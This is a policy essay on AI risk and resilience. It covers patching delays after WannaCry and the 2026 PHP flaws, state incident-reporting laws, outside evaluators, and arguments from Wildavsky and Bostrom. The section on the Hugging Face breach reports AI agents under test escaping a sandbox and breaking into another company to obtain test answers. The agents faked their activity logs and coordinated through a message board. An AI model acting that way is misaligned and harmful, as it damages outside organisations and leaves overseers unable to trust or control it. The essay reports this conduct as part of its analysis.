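The table compares Mandiant's five days with 59 days, the time between Microsoft's fix and the WannaCry attack of 2017.

| Time to repair half the systems | Still open after 5 days | Still open after 59 days |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 94% | 48% |
| 27 days | 88% | 22% |
| 7 days | 61% | 0.3% |
| 1 day | 3% | Almost none |

Real repairs do not follow such a smooth curve, and the Verizon and Mandiant figures cover different sets of flaws. But the calculation suggests that repairing flaws twice as fast, which would once have prevented much of the damage, now makes little difference by the time attacks begin. Defenders need to install urgent fixes within a day or two, which few organisations can do by hand.

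### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released the fix for the flaw that WannaCry later exploited. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers leaked the National Security Agency's tool for exploiting it. WannaCry began spreading on 12 May, only four weeks after the leak, and many organisations had still not installed the fix, which had been available for eight weeks.

England's National Health Service (NHS) was among the victims. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It estimated that they cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

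NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, warned the trusts in March and April to install the fix, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

Most of the infected NHS computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have updated them. Some medical scanners were harder to fix because they ran on Windows XP and only the manufacturer could update them. Microsoft had ended general support for XP in 2014 and released a free fix for it only after the attack began. The damage could have been worse, but a security researcher stopped much of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the malicious program checked.

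### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In the PHP case, attacks began before the fix was ready. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of a memory problem in 2024, when nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team considered several repairs, but each might break existing software, create new ways to crash a server or force changes to many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus and could not reach it, so work stalled repeatedly. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

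AI made the old problem urgent. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP through the programme on 30 July 2026. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to take control of a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz, who said that building such an attack was at the edge of what people could practically do and that frontier models had made it much easier. Other projects may also have bugs that their developers set aside because nobody could exploit them at the time.

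The repair then became the foundation's top security priority, but the release still came 71 days later. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the people involved tried to keep the flaws secret until the fixes were ready because AI models can write exploits so quickly. They nearly succeeded, but on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The PHP project moved the release up by only one day, to 21 October, because distributors were still packaging the fix.

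*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. The attackers may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Security agencies told organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking their systems offline. Alion (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* that the Wikimedia Foundation shut down some systems, making parts of Wikipedia temporarily unavailable. Websites of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre also went offline. Shutting down is a quick defence for an encyclopedia, but a hospital that needs its systems to treat patients may not have that option.

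Many operators lost time before they could install anything. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. By contrast, the developer Deniz (2026) says in *php2shell* that his team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours because it already had a list of its systems and automated ways to upgrade them. Deniz is promoting the tool his team used, but any organisation could keep such a list.

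#### Why the worst did not happen

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that there had been no wave of mass break-ins by 30 October. The developers had arranged for the largest web hosts to receive fixes before the public release, so a few companies could protect a large share of websites early. The flaws were also hard to exploit. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had begun blocking attacks hours before the fix came out. Its filter helped, but someone got past it in a public contest the company set up.

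Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks does not settle the question, because the early fixes and shutdowns may have prevented some attacks. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of attacks, thinks coordination worked but defenders were also lucky.

#### The systems left behind

Many servers could not simply install the new release. The day before it came out, the security company Modat scanned the internet and found 4.4 million PHP services. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) reports that about 79% of those with a known version ran one that PHP no longer supported. For three of these old versions, PHP published fixes only as source code, which someone has to build into a working program.

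A week after the release, the internet scanner ZoomEye counted about 2.65 million servers still running PHP 7.4, one of the unsupported versions (Blanco, 2026, *2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte*). That was more than three times the number running version 8.2, the oldest version with a full update. The count does not show how many servers were still vulnerable, since some owners may have applied the source-code fix.

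Even organisations that updated immediately had to update again. Someone published another serious flaw two days after the release, and PHP did not ship a fix until 19 November. That day's update fixed seven critical flaws in all, including a gap left by the October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### Why governments underinvest

Much of the benefit of a repair goes to people who do not pay for it. Suppose a water utility could spend $100,000 a year to reduce its annual risk of a serious attack from 1% to 0.5%. If an attack would cost the utility $2 million and its customers $20 million, the spending would save the utility an expected $10,000 a year and its customers $100,000. This is worthwhile for society but not for the utility. A government could pay the difference, but officials would get little credit because customers would never know which attack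 had been prevented.

PHP has a similar problem on a larger scale. Nearly 70% of websites depend on it, but Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project has one full-time employee, along with contractors and volunteers. Each company that uses PHP for free can hope that another will pay for PHP's security.

Resilience also requires many separate bodies to act, which delays defenders but not attackers. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and utilities, local governments, states and federal agencies share responsibility for them. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations sued, a court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October.

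Kapoor and Narayanan blame this kind of failure on the veto points and procedures that American government has accumulated over decades. They observe that, as of 2026, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures with support on both sides of the AI debate, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Members of Congress had sent a letter urging better coordination on cyber risks, but it contained only recommendations.

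By contrast, a president can act quickly against a few AI companies, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president power over private industry. Kapoor and Narayanan would require a stronger justification for measures that act on predicted harm, restrict people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. Restricting people who are not directly responsible and bypassing ordinary lawmaking also make restrictions politically easier, because most voters see little effect on themselves and Congress does not have to agree.

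If the US government cannot organise repairs for schools and water systems, Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to invest heavily in resilience may fail for the same reason. They answer that better policymaking is worth the effort because it would help with later technologies too. Restrictions also need competent officials, as the government's short-lived order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

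Toner makes a less demanding case for optimism. She notes that state and local governments, companies and individuals can all do useful work on resilience, so progress does not depend on one large coordinated effort. A city can replace its oldest servers without waiting for Congress. But poor cities, which most need outside money, are among the least able to do so.

### What schools, hospitals, utilities and small agencies have received

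American schools have received far less money for cybersecurity than they asked for. In 2023 the Federal Communications Commission proposed a three-year pilot programme to spend up to $200 million on schools and libraries. Applicants requested $3.7 billion, more than 18 times the budget, and in January 2025 the commission selected about 700 participants.

In its 2021 infrastructure law, Congress provided $1 billion over four years for state and local government cybersecurity, to be spread across thousands of public bodies, including small agencies with few technical staff. Microsoft and Google offered rural hospitals free or discounted security products in 2024. The US cyber defence agency CISA has offered water utilities free scans of their internet-facing systems, but the utilities still need someone to repair any flaws the scans find.

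More recently, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme have helped by providing access to AI models. PHP's experience supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that such help is not enough on its own. Its security team had access to restricted models from both companies, but the foundation says that without its funding it could not have had several people working full time on the October repair.

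### Ways to shorten the delay

Automatic updates are among the best-supported ways to speed up patching. In a 2015 study, Antonio Nappa and colleagues examined 1,593 flaws in ten common desktop programs, using data from 8.4 million computers. When an exploit appeared, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch, but programs that updated automatically were patched significantly faster. Automatic updates are less suitable for a hospital scanner or a power plant's control system, where a bad update could endanger people. They also cannot help a system whose supplier no longer writes fixes.

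Secure defaults protect people who never change their settings. In 2021 Google automatically turned on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity at login, for more than 150 million users, and reported that compromises of their accounts fell by half. Microsoft decided to block macros (small programs inside Office documents) by default in files from the internet. The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, as the change approached and began. But many attackers switched to other types of file, so the fall in macro attacks overstates the reduction in harm.

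AI-written fixes have done well in tests. In the 2025 final of a DARPA contest, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, while suppliers usually need weeks. But an AI-written patch still has to work with everything that depends on the software. In 2024 the PHP team had several possible repairs and could not decide which disadvantages to accept. Its members now use AI to sort and check reports, but a person still writes or reviews every patch. Faster patch-writing would also not have helped the NHS trusts that already had Microsoft's fix.

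Legal duties could make vendors pay for more of this work. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of digital products to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period, usually at least five years. Duties to report flaws under active attack apply from September 2026, and most other duties from December 2027, so it is too early to measure the law's effect on repair times. Some evidence supports placing duties on the organisations that run the software. The security ratings company Bitsight found in 2024 that US federal agencies, which must repair certain flaws by set deadlines, met those deadlines more often than other organisations.

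A duty on vendors works best when a company sells the software and can afford the repairs. PHP is free, and a heavy duty on its small foundation might only discourage people from maintaining it. The European law places lighter obligations on non-profits that support open-source software and the main burden on manufacturers that build it into commercial products. Those manufacturers have the revenue to fund repairs, but the law does not require them to contribute to the projects they rely on.

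## How reporting and monitoring reduce uncertainty about AI risk

Governments have to decide which defences to pay for first, but they know little about how often AI systems fail or how attackers use them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose that policymakers treat better evidence as a goal in itself and judge every AI policy partly by how much people would learn from it. They also want more research on how attackers use AI, and joint studies by researchers who disagree about its dangers.

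### The argument against catastrophe probabilities

They care so much about evidence partly because they distrust the probabilities that forecasters offer instead. They make the full argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

A forecaster can base a probability on a reference class (a set of similar past events) or on a reliable model of how the event would come about. Astronomers use both to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. People have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither is evidence of whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

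Estimates of AI risk still rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

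The participants also tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Past accuracy cannot show whose estimates of AI risk are right, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster.

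Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. The penalty is larger for underestimating a small risk than for overestimating it. If the true probability is one in a million, forecasting 1% adds an average of about 0.01 to the penalty, compared with forecasting the true probability. If the true probability is 1%, forecasting one in a million adds about 0.08. A forecaster who cannot tell which probability is correct therefore does better by giving the higher one.

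These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they do not show that the risk is small. A reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions would increase it, as their essay suggests. This objection weakens their prediction about restrictions more than it weakens their preference for policies that help under many assumptions.

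### Whether some risks are merely speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether its true value is zero but further research could settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the uncertainty. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observations would reduce the uncertainty much less. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous damage by pursuing goals its developers never intended, as a speculative risk like the asteroid.

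Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and his colleagues reject the distinction in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They point out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. New facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also change those estimates. They also argue that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly, because the two urge action against the erosion of social trust without a precise model of that risk either.

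Their second objection is that even if the distinction were sound, it would not justify inaction. They compare the reasoning to early dismissals of the coronavirus, and object to the idea that a government that is very uncertain should "act as if you're certain that it's safe".

The first objection is persuasive, though Alexander and his colleagues concede that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast than nuclear war. The second applies less well to Narayanan and Kapoor's programme, which includes early warning systems and mandatory reports of harm. The remaining disagreement is about whether governments should impose burdensome restrictions before the evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench bad policies and waiting can leave people unprotected.

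The AI Futures Project estimates that it agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about 75% of the time. Both camps support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. How much people learn from these measures depends on what happens to the information after something goes wrong.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off safety classifiers for the test and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

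Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the source on 21 July. But the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

Information was first lost inside OpenAI, where staff had warning signs but did not recognise the attack in time. The agents made the attack harder to detect by faking parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. A victim with less technical skill than Hugging Face might never have noticed it, and OpenAI would then have had no outside prompt to investigate.

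### Who had to report it

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, from bodily injury to more than $1 billion in damage. According to KPMG, one of these is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The theft of a dangerous model's weights would therefore not trigger that provision until it led to death or injury.

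The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face breach might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met them all. On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told California legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

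Under this definition, a developer must judge how serious an incident is before anyone outside has the information to check that judgement. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's light approach, which leaves companies room to experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks. This is a reasonable argument against detailed technical requirements but a weaker one against a lower reporting threshold, because companies' reports can be very short.

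An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the breach.

### What a report contains and who can read it

An SB 53 incident report needs only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also lets members of the public report incidents, but the emergency office has to review only the reports from developers.

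Those few facts would not have explained the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a useful investigation would answer, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to detect and stop them. They want regulators to have the power to demand these details.

Developers file incident reports through a confidential portal. Large developers also use it to submit summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. Confidentiality can make companies more willing to disclose information,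 and it can keep useful details from attackers. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking a company's account, and Arnold and Llerena warn that information is of little use if it stays in a state agency with limited authority.

The public will get an anonymised summary of incidents once a year. If incidents occurred evenly through the year, they would be six months old on average when the summary came out. Open-weight models have recently matched the cyber abilities of closed ones in four to seven months, so the public might learn of a dangerous ability only after anyone could download a model that has it.

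### The rules compared

New York originally planned a quite different law but amended it in March 2026 to match California's more closely, according to IAPP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the reporting deadlines still differ. The trade publication The Paypers reports that New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027.

| Law | Who receives reports | Timing and checks |
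|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life; no outside audit required |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency management and homeland security agency | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | European AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

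Similar laws are easier for companies to follow, but the three states have also copied the same gap. Regulators cannot catch each other's mistakes if they all use the same definition.

The European reporting duty depends on what counts as a "serious incident". Freshfields explains that the Commission's draft guidance on that term covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, and not the duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those providers have a reporting template, and the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

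Uncertainty about the duty may already have reduced reporting. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses two further incidents involving OpenAI. The company did not report the first, which affected the software-sharing service RubyGems in May 2026. It has not said whether it told the AI Office about the second, a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

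The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

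### What the first reports have revealed

The public has so far learned almost nothing from the state reporting laws. California's SB 53 is the only one in force, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. In August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing on the breach, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

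Most of what people know about AI models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems came from Hugging Face, voluntary disclosures by AI companies, outside investigators and journalists. After OpenAI described a breach by its models, the public learned that models from Anthropic and Meta had done the same. Reuters then linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

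The disclosures led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to announce an investigation. They also led OpenAI to ask the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). But in November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

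### Incident databases, misuse reports and transparency scores

The AI Incident Database collects failures and harms reported in the news. Narayanan and Kapoor value it but warn that news coverage is selective. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to be reported than a fraud that a small company keeps quiet. The database also does not record how often people used AI without trouble, so it is better for learning what kinds of failure occur than for estimating how common they are.

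AI companies can see misuse that never reaches the news. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Such reports can warn defenders about new methods, but the company chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders usually cannot check them.

These reports also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Britain's NCSC says that attackers have recently been using cheap open-weight models, so providers could see less misuse on their own services even as total misuse rises. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime remains limited.

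The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed some of the questions and made the test harder. A high score means that a company publishes a lot, which helps outsiders judge its safety but does not make its models safe.

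Companies may not publish the documents they promised, even when the law requires it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an accusation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models.

### Researchers and whistleblowers

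Independent researchers can find dangers that a company missed or kept quiet, but testing a model's safeguards may break the company's terms of use. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. Such a promise would protect researchers only from the company that made it. A law could cover every company, though it would need to stop attackers from posing as researchers.

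Employees can reveal what a company knew and when. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection mainly covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. An engineer outside the safety team who found a stolen copy of a model's weights could therefore have less protection than the colleagues responsible for preventing the theft. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to CSIS.

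### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine models before release, when the public knows least about them. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach and published how many agents were involved. But OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess its safeguards or its response. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not whether managers should have stopped them sooner.

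Later arrangements give evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

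Anthropic compared its evaluators to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners work for regulators, who can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can publish a worrying finding, but Anthropic decides how to respond. Evaluators may also underestimate a danger if a model recognises that it is being tested. Illinois will require audits by law, but not until 2028.

### When information leads to protection

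Narayanan and Kapoor think transparency is helpful whatever AI turns out to be. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A short incident report requires very little work and, unlike a ban on open weights, does not take away anyone's access.

But reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only after a company carries out a risk assessment, the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They recommend setting minimum standards for assessments and allowing companies to combine and anonymise some reports.

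The government's reaction to a finding can also make companies more reluctant to share others. In June 2026, after officials learned of a single jailbreak, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off two models. A company that expects such a response may hesitate to disclose the next jailbreak it finds. Officials could reduce this reluctance by publishing in advance how they would respond to findings of different severity.

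Some companies already set themselves rules of this kind. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a "Critical" rating requires the company to halt development until safeguards and security meet a specified standard. Fortune (2026) reports that in August, after finding that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until stronger security was in place. OpenAI acted on the finding before release, but it both made the finding and decided what to pause.

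When attacks target other organisations, the warning also has to reach people who can defend themselves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers send safety-critical information to governments and other developers, who would decide how to respond. Developers would also share key points with independent experts. The earlier model of delay gives an idea of the effect of slow warnings. In that model, defenders who repair quickly and have a six-month head start leave 37% of weaknesses exposed, but 51% if they hear of the danger two months late.

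Faster deadlines would help only if companies could meet them without neglecting the emergency. Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where a full report would get in the way, a company could send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the incident. If a model were stolen, the notice could let software suppliers and hospitals start urgent repairs while investigators worked out how the thief got in.

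## When resilience works: harm must be noticed in time and be recoverable

In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within the hour. Automated high-frequency trading may have contributed, and the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the crash as an example of how governments can regulate a technology when it is put to consequential uses.

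The crash was unusually easy to learn from. Everyone saw it, investigators knew which market to examine, and the market survived. Critics of resilience object that some AI harms will be very different. Their objection has three premises:

- Resilience depends on learning from harm.
- People can learn from a harm only if they notice it and trace it to the right cause.
- They can use the lesson only if society survives the first instance.

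A risk is legible if people can see and understand it early enough to act. A harm is recoverable if society can survive it, repair it and learn from it.

Resilience depends only partly on learning from harm. A hospital can make backups before anyone attacks it, and it can learn from drills or from attacks on other hospitals. But someone still has to know what to prepare for, and much of that knowledge comes from earlier failures.

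### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought it usually does better to learn from its mistakes and recover in better shape. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky thought a government should rely on anticipation, meaning efforts to prevent errors, only if it can predict the danger well and knows what to do about it.

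| | People know what to do | People do not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger is predictable** | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| **Danger is unpredictable** | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

Wildavsky thought that when either condition is missing, prevention might do more harm than good, partly because it could block technologies that would have made people safer.

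Wildavsky's rule favours anticipation for some AI risks. Experts can predict roughly what an engineered pandemic would do, and they know that screening DNA orders makes one harder to start. They can predict much less about an AI system with goals of its own and have few proven remedies, so there the rule favours resilience. But neither of the rule's conditions concerns whether society could recover from the harm.

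He also argued that people should try unfamiliar things in small doses to maintain their ability to cope with surprises. A company could do this by giving an AI agent access to one office's records before the whole firm's. The method works if a small trial can cause only a small harm, but it fails for anything that spreads or copies itself, since one infected person can start a pandemic.

Short thinks Wildavsky goes too far in arguing that, because society keeps getting safer despite new hazards, new technologies must bring more safety than danger. Short replies that many of the "new" hazards were old ones that scientists discovered through research and careful monitoring. Governments supported much of that monitoring, so anticipation helped people learn. Short also asks whether it is fair for some people to suffer from other people's experiments, and warns that damage to the natural world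 may be approaching the point where recovery is impossible.

Even an obvious accident can be hard to learn from. Short describes Lee Clarke's study of a 1981 electrical fire that spread toxic soot through a state office building in Binghamton, New York. The building was fairly new and the state had access to the best available science, but experts could not define the danger precisely enough to guide the response. More than 20 organisations struggled to agree on what the problem was and who was responsible for it, and they turned to formal risk assessment only after long negotiations. An AI failure that crossed several companies' systems could cause similar confusion.

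### Harms that allow no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that society may not survive the first instance of some harms. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

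Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have widely varying motives. A few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or more than halves world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

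In one comparison, Bostrom considers two equally difficult attacks that differ in whether civilisation could recover. In the first case, five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. In the second, the same five people could make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably not last more than a few years. Only the bomb would leave governments time to respond after the first successful attack.

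Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists made a mistake that people could survive. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a fishing boat, but the scientists could correct their calculations. Twelve years earlier, Edward Teller had raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and calculations had indicated that it would not. If those calculations had been wrong, nobody would have been left to correct them.

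Bostrom also explains why it may not help much to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. He estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from technologies that put such destruction within an individual's reach by only about 5% to 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Suppose the answer is equally likely to fall anywhere across k orders of magnitude, up to the number of attackers who now exist. Halving that number helps only if the answer lies in the top half of the range, which covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude:

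reduction in risk = log₁₀(2) / k ≈ 0.3 / k

The reduction is 10% when k is 3 and 5% when k is 6. But for ransomware, halving the number of criminals might prevent roughly half the attacks.

Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of an attack. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. In some scenarios the system would have to be in place before the dangerous invention. He mostly leaves the disadvantages to a fuller evaluation, but they are enormous. A government that controlled such a system could use it to crush any opposition.

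Supporters of resilience can accept Bostrom's point about timing without accepting his "freedom tags". He also proposes speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so protection arrives first. For instance, he suggests that a few closely monitored providers could supply synthetic DNA, so fewer people would need their own synthesis machines.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), treat advance protection and recovery as parts of one system. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" more broadly, to include much of what this paper calls response and some of what it calls prevention.

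A catastrophe causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so the probability is:

P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response then fails) × P(resilience then fails)

Multiplying hypothetical values of 10%, 20% and 5% gives 0.1%, and halving any one of them halves the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in every layer.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of risk that people create without knowing it. An unseen risk comes from a small group, such as scientists working on an unprecedented technology. A latent risk comes from something that large numbers of people do, and it can stay hidden because the damage is delayed or indirect. For example, builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it harmed health. Holding people responsible for such risks gives them a reason to be careful,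 but the researchers warn that it often also gives them a reason to hide what they find.

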